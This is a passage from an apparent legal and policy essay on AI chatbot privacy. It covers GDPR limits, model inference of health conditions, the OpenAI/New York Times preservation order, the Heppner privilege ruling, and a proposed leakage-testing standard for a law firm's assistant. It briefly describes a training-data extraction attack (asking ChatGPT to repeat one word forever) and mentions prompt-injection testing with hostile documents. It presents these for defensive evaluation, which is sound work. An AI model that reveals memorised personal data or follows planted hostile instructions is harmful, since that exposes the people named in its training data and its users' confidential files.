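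That month OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Personalised ads were on by default and could draw on past conversations if the user had memory switched on. All five providers promised in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers those promises genuine. (The comparison covers what providers disclosed, since Christakis did not inspect their systems.)

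If a provider's terms allow these uses, no boundary fails. Privacy law can still forbid them. Suppose a user in France asks a chatbot about a divorce and a course of antidepressants, and the provider later trains on the conversation. A regulator would have to work through several points:

1. The provider collected the text to answer a question. It needs to show that training is a separate lawful purpose or is compatible with the first.
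2. It needs a lawful basis for training. A setting that is on by default is not consent under the GDPR, so the provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It must then show that the interest is lawful, that it needs this data to pursue it, and that the user's rights do not outweigh it.
3. The antidepressants reveal something about the user's health. Legitimate interests are not enough for health data, and the provider needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent.
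4. The user must be told about the training and be able to object.

The conversation also contains details about the user's spouse, who may never have used the chatbot or agreed to anything. Even explicit consent from the user would not cover the spouse.

Using personal data for advertising is harder to justify than using it for training. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that Meta's legitimate interests did not allow it to personalise advertising with users' data without their consent. Users may also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. The GDPR would generally not protect the American users in OpenAI's test, who would have to rely on state privacy laws and the ban on deceptive practices.

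Reusing conversations helps providers find mistakes, and human review can reveal dangerous uses. The more serious complaint is that people confide in a chatbot under terms they have not understood, although Christakis did not find "a landscape of abuse". The study's main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, short retention, little human review and strong encryption. The drawback is that a provider that cannot read a conversation may miss a user in danger. The Council of Europe notes the same conflict between privacy and safety in AI companions.

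A security standard would become much more useful once a provider made such a promise. A sealed conversation that reached a training set would then be a leak under the system's own rules. A tester with access to the training store could plant canaries in sealed conversations, click the thumbs-up button and check whether any canary reached the store.

### A model that infers a health condition

An employee uses an AI assistant at work for several months. The employee asks for snacks that keep blood sugar steady, moves meetings away from mealtimes and mentions being thirsty all the time. The assistant infers that the employee probably has diabetes and adds this to its notes, which only the employee can see.

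Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose 1% of employees have a certain condition, and each of three remarks is five times as common among people who have it as among people who do not. The odds start at 1 to 99. If the remarks are independent, the odds after all three are

(1 × 5 × 5 × 5) to 99 = 125 to 99

which is a probability of about 56%. The figures are invented, and real remarks are rarely independent, so the true probability could be lower. But no single remark would have given the condition away.

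Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well models do this with real text by giving GPT-4 the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asking it to guess attributes such as location, income and age. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. The attributes did not include health, so the result shows a general ability rather than an accuracy rate for diagnoses. The Council of Europe cites later work by Lermen and colleagues (2026), who used language models to identify people behind pseudonymous accounts on a large scale.

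Some of these guesses reflect what is common in a group. The Council of Europe's draft describes a study in which AI agents predicted people's survey answers with up to 80% accuracy after a two-hour interview, and 60% accuracy from basic demographic facts alone. A guess based mostly on someone's age and job can be wrong about that person and still affect how others treat them.

Barberá and Popa-Fabre point out that a phone's light sensor can also give clues to sleep patterns or seasonal depression. A language model that combines such signals could infer details about someone's health without access to their conversations or medical records.

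The employee's assistant would pass a leakage test. The diagnosis was not in any file, so the test would have no permission to check and nowhere to plant a canary, and nobody else received the diagnosis. Privacy law can still apply. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, even if the data does not state it. In 2024 the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although no prescription was involved. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is more explicit, because its definition of health data includes conclusions that software draws from other information.

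If a model could deduce an illness from almost any long conversation, then under a broad reading of these cases almost every log might count as health data, and ordinary assistants would need explicit consent to operate. A more workable rule would depend on whether the system actually draws the conclusion, stores it or acts on it. The courts have not settled where to draw the line for language models.

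A standard can still help. A firm could forbid its assistant to record guesses about health, and a tester could check by feeding the assistant months of invented remarks and searching its notes for such guesses. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, a short instruction removed most of the extra inferences that memory had made possible. If the firm's rules bar managers from learning about employees' health, including by inference, an assistant that tells a manager about the suspected diabetes has leaked information in the ordinary sense.

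### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model's parameters contain personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself as well as to its inputs and outputs. A company that shared the model would be sharing personal data, and people could ask the developer to remove their data from it.

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and adjusts parameters that reflect the relationships between those tokens, so on this view no record about a person remains. People could still exercise their rights over the system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. ICLE's argument that models are not databases supports a similar conclusion.

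The EDPB took a different position in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

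Cheap attacks therefore count against a developer. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe one from 2023, in which researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to reproduce training text, including a person's email signature. The attack cost about $200 in computing. Repeating "company" produced training text 164 times as often as repeating "know", so a tester who tried only a few words could easily have missed the problem.

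Research on models' internal workings gives some support to both sides. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers found a pattern of activity linked to Margaret Thatcher that responded to her age at death, her office and Downing Street. That looks more like stored knowledge about a person than Hamburg's account suggests. But Thatcher was very famous, and the finding does not show that a model holds anything similar about a private person who appeared once in its training data.

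The EDPB's approach is more convincing because it depends on what people can get out of a model. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". If a model were trained on text about 10 million people, and an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of recovering any given person's details, the risk to each person would be tiny, but the attacker could expect to recover details about ten people. The opinion does not state whether such a model would be anonymous.

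A leakage standard could supply the evidence for this decision. The EDPB expects developers to document how they selected and filtered their data and how well the model resisted extraction attacks. These requirements overlap heavily with the memorisation tests already described. A general model might pass, but one that a firm has fine-tuned on client files probably would not, so the firm should treat that model as personal data if the files name people.

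If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete part of the dataset or, if that would not be enough, the model itself. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, only to any new personal data that users feed into it. A firm that deploys someone else's model should also check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The firm would normally have to ask the developer for the records, since it cannot find this out by testing the model.

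## The order to keep ChatGPT conversations and the limits of technical confidentiality

A court can order a provider to keep conversations that privacy law requires it to delete. OpenAI faced this conflict in May 2025, in a copyright case that did not involve most of the people whose conversations it had to keep.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they built ChatGPT by copying millions of the newspaper's articles without permission. Other news organisations later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs, which might contain copies of their articles, and suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats.

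### The preservation order

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and pointed to privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would set aside or anonymize those chats without an order, according to Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. On 13 May, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

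OpenAI objected the next day that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang declined to reconsider. At a hearing on 27 May, the judge said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Many other users presumably deleted chats about their health or marriage. A few users tried to join the case to object, but the court refused because they were not parties to it.

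OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains which services the order covered:

| Service | Usual practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Deleted chats leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Kept |
| API, the connection developers use to build on OpenAI's models | Logs deleted after 30 days | Kept |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats | Exempt |
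| API with zero data retention | Prompts and answers never logged | Nothing to keep |

The order did not cover the last two services, for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, which Wang could have included but chose to exempt. Under zero data retention, OpenAI stored no chats for the order to cover.

OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve conversations as of 26 September 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. In October, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September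 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

### Why perfect deletion would not have helped

Suppose OpenAI's deletion software worked perfectly, and a user in Chicago deleted a chat on 20 May 2025.

1. The chat disappears from the user's account immediately. The software schedules its permanent deletion for 19 June at the latest.
2. US law requires a party to a lawsuit to take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can impose penalties if a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. Companies usually comply through a legal hold, an instruction that suspends the deletion of certain records.
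3. Wang's order determines what this hold must cover. The user's request cannot override it, and OpenAI's promise to delete chats already makes an exception for legal duties.
4. Before 19 June, OpenAI puts the chat in a separate store instead of deleting it.
5. On 26 September, normal deletion resumes for most newly deleted chats, but this one stays in the store. If the user had been in Paris, OpenAI would generally no longer have had to keep it.

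A tester who planted a canary in that chat and searched OpenAI's ordinary systems for it in July would have found nothing, and might have concluded that no copy existed. The copy in the separate store would not count as a leak if the system's rules allowed for legal holds. Encryption would not have protected the chat, because a court can order a company that has the key to decrypt it.

A provider with European users can face conflicting duties. The GDPR allows a firm to process data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A US court order does not qualify by itself, so the firm needs another legal ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending the lawsuit.

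### The sample of 20 million conversations

The later dispute was about conversations that users had not deleted. The news organisations wanted a sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* reports that the demand fell to 120 million before the parties turned to a sample of 20 million.

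OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In its appeal, OpenAI argued that by the news organisations' own estimate only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim that ChatGPT recites their articles. In a letter quoted by Willison, it said that courts do not let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

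In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from the whole sample and produce it. She noted that another court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of five million records in a similar case. Even conversations that don't reproduce articles could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for news sites, which matters to whether the copying was "fair use" (copying that US law allows without permission). A search for the plaintiffs' articles would miss most of that evidence.

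Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq, the judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material protected them adequately. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had submitted their words voluntarily.

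*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) argues that anonymisation does not solve the privacy problem. This is a reasonable concern, because a chat that mentions a rare illness and a job in a small town could identify its author even without a name. However, the chats were not made public, and OpenAI says it complied under tight controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

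In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, again with identifying details removed, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports. The logs predated a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

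The news organisations asked for sanctions in July, and their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it would keep defending users' privacy. No ruling on the motion has been widely reported. On 2 November, the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were also still waiting for a ruling on the main question, fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

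### What a standard can do before a lawsuit

A standard cannot exempt a firm from a court order, but it can reduce how much information the order reaches, most effectively by requiring the firm to collect less. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. His criticism is a little unfair, since many users want to return to old conversations. A standard could still require firms to offer a mode that stores nothing and to check that their suppliers comply, since some inference providers have not.

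Even a policy of not storing user data does not protect it completely. In a 2007 case against the file-sharing site TorrentSpy, a federal court in California ordered the company to start keeping user data that its servers had held only briefly in working memory.

Shorter retention also reduces the number of prompts that a legal hold preserves. The firm in the earlier example, with 2,000 queries a day, would have 730,000 prompts in storage when a hold arrives if it keeps them for a year, but 60,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. A hold as long as OpenAI's, 136 days, would add 272,000, bringing the totals to about 1 million and 332,000. The firm has to choose the shorter period before it expects a lawsuit, because cutting retention afterwards could look like destroying evidence.

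A firm that stores each client's records separately can limit a legal hold to one client and continue deleting the others' records. Wang had asked OpenAI about separating users' data four months before the order, and a workable proposal might have led to a narrower one. The final agreement suggests that separation was feasible, since OpenAI could find the accounts linked to particular domains. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate ways of sharing data.

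When a legal hold begins, a firm should tell users which records it covers and who can open them, unless a court forbids this. OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, 23 days after the order. A standard could set a deadline of a week. An auditor could also delete a chat containing a canary during a hold and check that only the legal team can open the remaining copy. After the hold ends, the auditor could check that the copy is gone.

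### Privilege and the *Heppner* ruling

Protecting a conversation from hackers does not give anyone the right to withhold it from a court. That right comes from privilege, a rule that protects certain confidential communications from disclosure even when they are relevant. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories.

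The leading ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. His lawyers said the documents were privileged.

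Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal trial court opinion, rejected the claim. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, that both intend to keep and do keep confidential, and that serve to obtain or provide legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these tests:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
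- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities.
- Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice from it, although Rakoff considered this a closer call. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Claude disclaimed giving legal advice.

Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make Heppner's documents privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, if the manufacturer's chief executive pasted the settlement memo into a consumer chatbot and asked whether $4 million was a good deal, the other side might be able to demand the conversation.

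The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not protect the documents either. Rakoff held that it covers work done by lawyers or at their request, and Heppner had acted on his own.

The confidentiality argument is the least convincing part of the ruling. Email companies also reserve the right to give messages to the authorities, yet an email to a lawyer can be privileged. A business contract that forbids training on the user's data and limits disclosure would make a stronger case for confidentiality, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that tools under such contracts may be treated differently. Rakoff also suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, therefore rejects the idea that using AI automatically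 waives privilege.

A leakage standard could help a firm prove confidentiality by documenting who can read the firm's prompts. It could not have helped Heppner, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's security and deletion practices made no difference once the agents found the documents in his home.

### Rulings that protected AI conversations

Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a federal court in Michigan treated the AI-assisted work of a plaintiff without a lawyer as work product. The law each court applied partly explains the different results. *Warner* was a civil case, and the federal civil rule protects material prepared by "a party or its representative", so a party can claim the protection without a lawyer. Rakoff applied earlier decisions that tied the doctrine to lawyers' own thinking. But the courts still disagree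 to some extent, since Rakoff also declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil decision from the same district that did not require a lawyer's direction.

*You Consulted AI Before Turning to a Lawyer* (Gil, 2026), a Hebrew article in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court also protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. None of these trial-court rulings binds courts elsewhere, so users cannot safely assume that their conversations are protected.

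### Whether AI conversations should have their own privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" during the dispute over deleted chats, as VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports. The argument for it resembles the one for existing privileges, which is that people need to speak frankly to get good advice. Many now take legal and medical problems to a chatbot, including some who cannot afford a professional. Without a privilege, people who can't pay for a lawyer's confidential advice may create evidence for the other side when they ask a chatbot about a mistake.

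The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, answers that privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot has no licence that could be revoked. Every privilege also keeps relevant evidence from courts, and a privilege for chatbot conversations could cover an enormous amount, since OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. It could also protect the companies that make chatbots, because a conversation in which a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice might be the best evidence against its maker. Such a privilege could also have kept evidence of copying from the news organisations.

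A narrower privilege would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only requests for legal or medical help, belong to the user instead of the company, and exclude conversations used to plan a crime. Courts could be allowed to override it when a party had no other way to get the evidence. But judges would still have to decide which parts of a long conversation were requests for help, and reading the conversation to decide this would reduce the user's privacy.

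No standards body or company can create such a privilege. Standards and contracts bind only those who agree to them, so they don't bind a prosecutor or an opponent in court who never agreed. If private promises could block a court's demand for evidence, any company could withhold its records by promising its customers secrecy.

Rule 501 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence leaves privilege mainly to federal judges, unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. The Supreme Court used this power in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) to recognise a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists, noting that all 50 states already had some form of it. A privilege for AI conversations has no comparable support yet. A state legislature could create one for its own courts, and federal courts would generally apply it in civil cases decided under that state's law.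 A state privilege would not have protected Heppner, because federal law governs privilege in federal criminal cases.

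## A worked example: the standard applied to a law firm's document assistant

The requirements proposed so far are easier to judge when applied to a single system. The law firm and figures in this example are invented. The firm has 100 lawyers, and its document assistant answers 2,000 queries a day. One client is the manufacturer that would accept $4 million in its patent dispute, according to its settlement memo. Another client makes competing machines. The firm advises this rival only on supply contracts, and the rival has no part in the dispute, but the memo would show it how weak the manufacturer considers its own patent. Each client has a separate team of lawyers, and neither team may see the other client's files.

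The firm bought the assistant from a software company, the application builder. When a lawyer asks a question, the builder's software searches the firm's 50,000 files, copies the passages it finds into a prompt, and sends the prompt to a model on another company's servers. The assistant can also search the web and send emails. It starts without memory between sessions, and nobody has fine-tuned the model on the firm's files.

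### One claim for each boundary

Each boundary needs a claim that a test could prove false. A promise to "keep clients' information confidential" is too vague for that, so the specification makes six claims:

| Boundary | Claim | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and prompts | A passage enters a prompt only if the user may open its file | Check every pairing of lawyer and file, then ask 30,000 questions aimed at canaries in files the user may not open | A wrong permission, or a canary in a prompt or answer |
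| One user and another | No user can load another user's conversation | Try to load saved conversations from every type of account | Any success |
| Assistant and outside tools | No text leaves in a web search or email until a lawyer approves it | Outside testers attack the assistant for three weeks, using hostile documents and web pages | Any text sent without approval |
| Firm and model provider | Prompts go only to listed companies, which delete them after answering | Inspect storage and security logs, and send canary passwords every month | A stored prompt, an unlisted recipient or a login attempt with a canary |
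| Assistant and logs | Logs record users, files and times, but no text from files | Search the logs for every canary used in the other tests | Any canary |
| Drafts and outsiders | Before a lawyer can send a draft, the software lists every file behind it | Request 300 drafts and compare each list with the prompt | A missing file |

A canary for the first test could be an invented memo with a settlement figure of $4,317,206. The assistant might paraphrase this as "a little over $4 million", which an exact search of its answers would miss. A person or an automated judge therefore needs to check the answers, but the tester can search the prompts for the exact figure because the software copies passages into them word for word.

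Only the first test is meant to produce a leakage rate. For the attacks on tools, the testers should report their effort and methods instead.

### Setting the limit

The firm wants 95% confidence that the leakage rate across the first boundary is below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, that requires about 30,000 independent trials without a leak.

At exactly that rate, 2,000 queries a day would produce 73 leaks a year if every query targeted files that the user may not see, as every test question does. That would seem far too many for a firm with rival clients, but few everyday questions target such files. If only one in 100 does, the upper limit falls to about 0.7 leaks a year. The firm would have to estimate that share from its own records.

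A pass mark of no leaks in 30,000 trials is strict. A system that leaks once in 100,000 questions, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail about 26% of the time. After a failure, the builder should find the cause, fix it and start again with new questions. If the builder just repeated the test until the system passed, a system right at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The report must therefore include failed runs.

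### When 30,000 trials are impractical

At five cents a question, the computing for 30,000 questions costs $1,500, but a person who spent two minutes reading each answer would need 1,000 hours. It is also hard to write 30,000 questions that differ enough to count as independent trials.

The best alternative is to rely on software that can be inspected completely. With 100 lawyers and 50,000 files, there are 5 million possible pairings. The permission software should give the same answer each time, so a computer can check every pairing without using the model. This check needs no confidence level because it involves no sampling, but it covers only the permission software. A cache that bypasses it could still leak, and the 30,000 questions are meant to find such routes. If running the model is too expensive, the tester can run only the searches and inspect the passages they return.

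The firm can also collect trials from ordinary use. At 2,000 queries a day, it would have 30,000 trials in 15 days. A separate program would compare the files used to build each prompt with the firm's list of who works for which client. It must not reuse the permission software's answers, or it would repeat the same mistakes. Everyday questions are less likely to cause leaks than questions designed to do so, so this result would describe normal use only. Real clients would bear the risk during those 15 days, so the firm should begin with files that would do little harm if they leaked.

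If none of this is possible, the firm should state a weaker limit. For example, 3,000 test questions without a leak support a leak rate below 1 in 1,000. If it can show only that limit, the firm should keep the settlement memo and similar files out of the assistant.

### Who has to do what

Three companies contribute to this system, and each could assume that another is checking a boundary. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, a law-review essay, argues that standards are essential in such arrangements because they settle which company handles each function. The specification divides the work as follows:

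| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Name every company that handles prompts; delete prompts on schedule, including from security logs; give 30 days' notice of a new model; report when any theft began and ended |
| Application builder | Check permissions before a passage enters a prompt; hold outgoing text for approval; keep the logs; arrange the tests; fix or switch off a faulty feature by a deadline |
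| Law firm | Keep the list of each client's lawyers up to date; decide who may receive what; approve new tools; train its lawyers; tell clients about leaks |

The firm's first duty is easy to overlook. If a lawyer leaves the manufacturer's team in March but the firm doesn't update its list until May, the builder's software will keep showing that lawyer the memo, even though it is working exactly as specified.

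The firm can't inspect the model provider's servers, so it needs promises it can enforce. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, advises them to get written assurances about privacy and security that cover both the model provider and the application. A firm that runs its own AI tool takes on all the security risks itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides duties in a similar way. Its AI Controls Matrix lists 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with guidance for five roles (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The law firm would have the role of "AI customer". Auditors following the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* look at how such a firm assesses its suppliers, configures the system, trains users and logs incidents.

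The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, which apply to companies that combine several models and services, call for assessments that cover whole workflows, data flows and connected outside services. This approach also suits the builder, because a single query passes the memo through the search, the prompt and the model provider's servers.

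### Changes that require a new test

Four changes to the system would require the firm and the builder to repeat some of the tests:

| Change | New risk | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Text has another way out | Attacks that use the tool, and the log search |
| Wider permissions | More people or programs can reach a file | All pairings, and the questions aimed at canaries |
| Added memory | Information can pass from one session to a later one | Plant canaries in the manufacturer's sessions and try to draw them out in the rival's sessions over several weeks |
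| A new model | The model may follow hostile instructions that the old one ignored, or write different search queries | The attacks and the questions aimed at canaries |

A new model does not require another check of all 5 million pairings unless the permission software has changed too.

Existing schemes cover some of these changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment every year and after significant changes, such as a new model or a security incident. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires security tests at least once a year and before a company deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure. A builder could argue that a memory feature is neither a new model nor new infrastructure, so a leakage standard should name all four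 changes.

A new model version, an edited prompt template or updated documents can alter an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the application's code (Zhiyin Zhou, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, 2026). To catch such changes, the builder could ask the assistant 100 canary questions every night. If an unannounced change raised the leakage rate to 1 in 100, this test would have a 63% chance of catching it on the first night and a 95% chance within three nights. It would be much less likely to catch a rise to 1 in 10,000, so it cannot replace the full test.

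### Three ways to check the claims

The cheapest check is a self-declaration, in which the builder answers questions about its own product. The AI Controls Matrix comes with a 320-question questionnaire for this purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a company can publish its answers in a public registry without an outside audit. The company can earn an extra badge if its answers pass an automated check, but that check does not test the product.

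In a customer audit, the firm runs its own tests on the assistant. Even a small audit can expose an exaggerated claim. If the builder's claimed leakage rate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, the firm has only a 3% chance of seeing any leak in 300 questions, so a single leak would cast serious doubt on the claim. Finding no leaks would do little to support it. The firm is also best placed to check its own list of lawyers and clients. But a builder with 200 customers would struggle to host 200 audits, and a large model provider is unlikely to open its storage to one law firm.

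Outside certification lets many customers rely on the same assessment. HITRUST offers an AI security certification to companies that provide AI systems but not to those that only use them, so the builder could apply but the law firm could not. For a generative model that retrieves confidential files, HITRUST lists 44 AI requirements in version 11.4 of its framework, including limits on data access, output filtering and logging. It assesses them only alongside the company's general security, because an AI system also depends on ordinary servers and software. The builder may be able to rely on its model platform's certified results for 25 of the 44 requirements, though only in part for 21 of those.

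HITRUST's evidence mostly shows whether a company has suitable safeguards and uses them. For example, an assessor might check a sample of security test reports to confirm that the company tested at least once a year and acted on the results. The law firm would not learn from this how many questions the tester asked or how many canaries leaked. A company can also pass without fully meeting every requirement. The certificate lasts one or two years and does not cover privacy or users' behaviour, such as pasting the memo into an unapproved chatbot.

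Companies can also have an outside assessor check them against the AI Controls Matrix, as an extension of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certification or a SOC 2 audit. Bregkou describes controls for data centres, encryption and prompt injection, among other subjects, but doesn't give a maximum leakage rate, so the firm would still need the builder's own test results.

AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, has a control related to the firm's main worry, but meeting it may not be enough. According to myctrl.tools' *Prevent cross-customer data exposure*, the control requires safeguards to keep one customer's data from reaching another, with a check every 12 months. The builder's customers are law firms, so it could keep two firms' data apart and still show one firm's lawyers the wrong client's files. The typical evidence also includes a contract or terms of service, which proves that the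 builder made a promise but not that it kept it.

A security certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes the accusations and says its customers' reports are similar because they use standard templates.

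For this firm, the three methods work best together. An outside tester should test the assistant and publish the test method, and a certifier should inspect the model provider's storage. The firm should check its own permissions and repeat 300 of the questions. Self-declaration is enough for matters like staff training, where a false declaration would do less harm.

### How the design compares with Yoo's criteria

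The first of Yoo's five components of a good AI standard is a set of substantive performance requirements, which the six claims supply. Yoo expects these requirements to vary between industries and points to a standard for self-driving cars that covers seven common driving scenarios instead of every road. A leakage standard for law firms could similarly describe a few common situations, such as a firm with two rival clients or a lawyer who changes teams, while a standard for hospitals would need to describe different ones.

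The design is weakest on data disclosure. Yoo wants developers to describe the sources, accuracy, age and range of their training data, and how much of it is synthetic. The specification requires none of this, because most of it affects whether answers are correct, not who receives the firm's files. The firm would still need the model provider's memorisation results, and it would need another standard to judge accuracy.

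Yoo argues that no test can cover every situation, so developers should combine several kinds of test and disclose them. The specification combines a full check of permissions, sampled questions, attacks, inspections and nightly tests. Yoo also demands that someone review how a system performs after deployment. The nightly tests help with this, but the firm would have to investigate real incidents as well.

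Customers need to know what defences a system has, but the same details can help attackers. The builder could publish the testers' methods, hours and results, but share the details of a successful attack only with customers until it has fixed the flaw.

Yoo's last component is an acceptable level of risk, which should be judged against what would happen without the technology, not against perfection. Suppose the firm knows of three emails a year that its lawyers send to the wrong person. The assistant's ceiling of 0.7 leaks a year is lower, but the assistant does not replace email, so its leaks would add to those mistakes. The comparison would be fairer if the assistant replaced a search tool that also showed lawyers the wrong files.

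Yoo lets the supplier state what risk it regards as acceptable and lets customers decide whether they agree. The manufacturer has no say in that arrangement, although its secret is at stake. A court applying Hand's formula would count the manufacturer's loss. Yoo also argues that the company selling the final product has a strong incentive to make it safe because it bears most of the liability. That incentive is weaker for leaks, because a client who never learns of a leak will not sue.

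### Using the results under existing law

The test results could help the firm under several laws, but none of those laws treats the specification as proof of compliance.

| Requirement | Legal duty it helps to evidence | Question left to statute |
|---|---|---|
| Check permissions before a passage enters a prompt | Reasonable care in negligence; a lawyer's reasonable efforts to protect client information | Whether the firm may use the personal data in the file at all |
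| Hold outgoing text for approval | A trade-secret owner's reasonable measures to keep the secret | What remedies the owner has if a competitor gets it |
| List suppliers and inspect deletion | Security appropriate to the risk under the GDPR | Whether the data may go abroad, and when a court may order a supplier to keep it |
| Record which files the assistant opened | Finding out whose data leaked, so that the firm can notify them | Which leaks require notice, and how quickly |
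| Test again after a change | Regular testing of security under the GDPR | What fines or compensation follow a failure |
| Keep a written security programme | Part of the defence under some safe-harbour laws | Which standards qualify, and which claims the defence covers |

### A statement of conformance

The firm might publish a statement like this:

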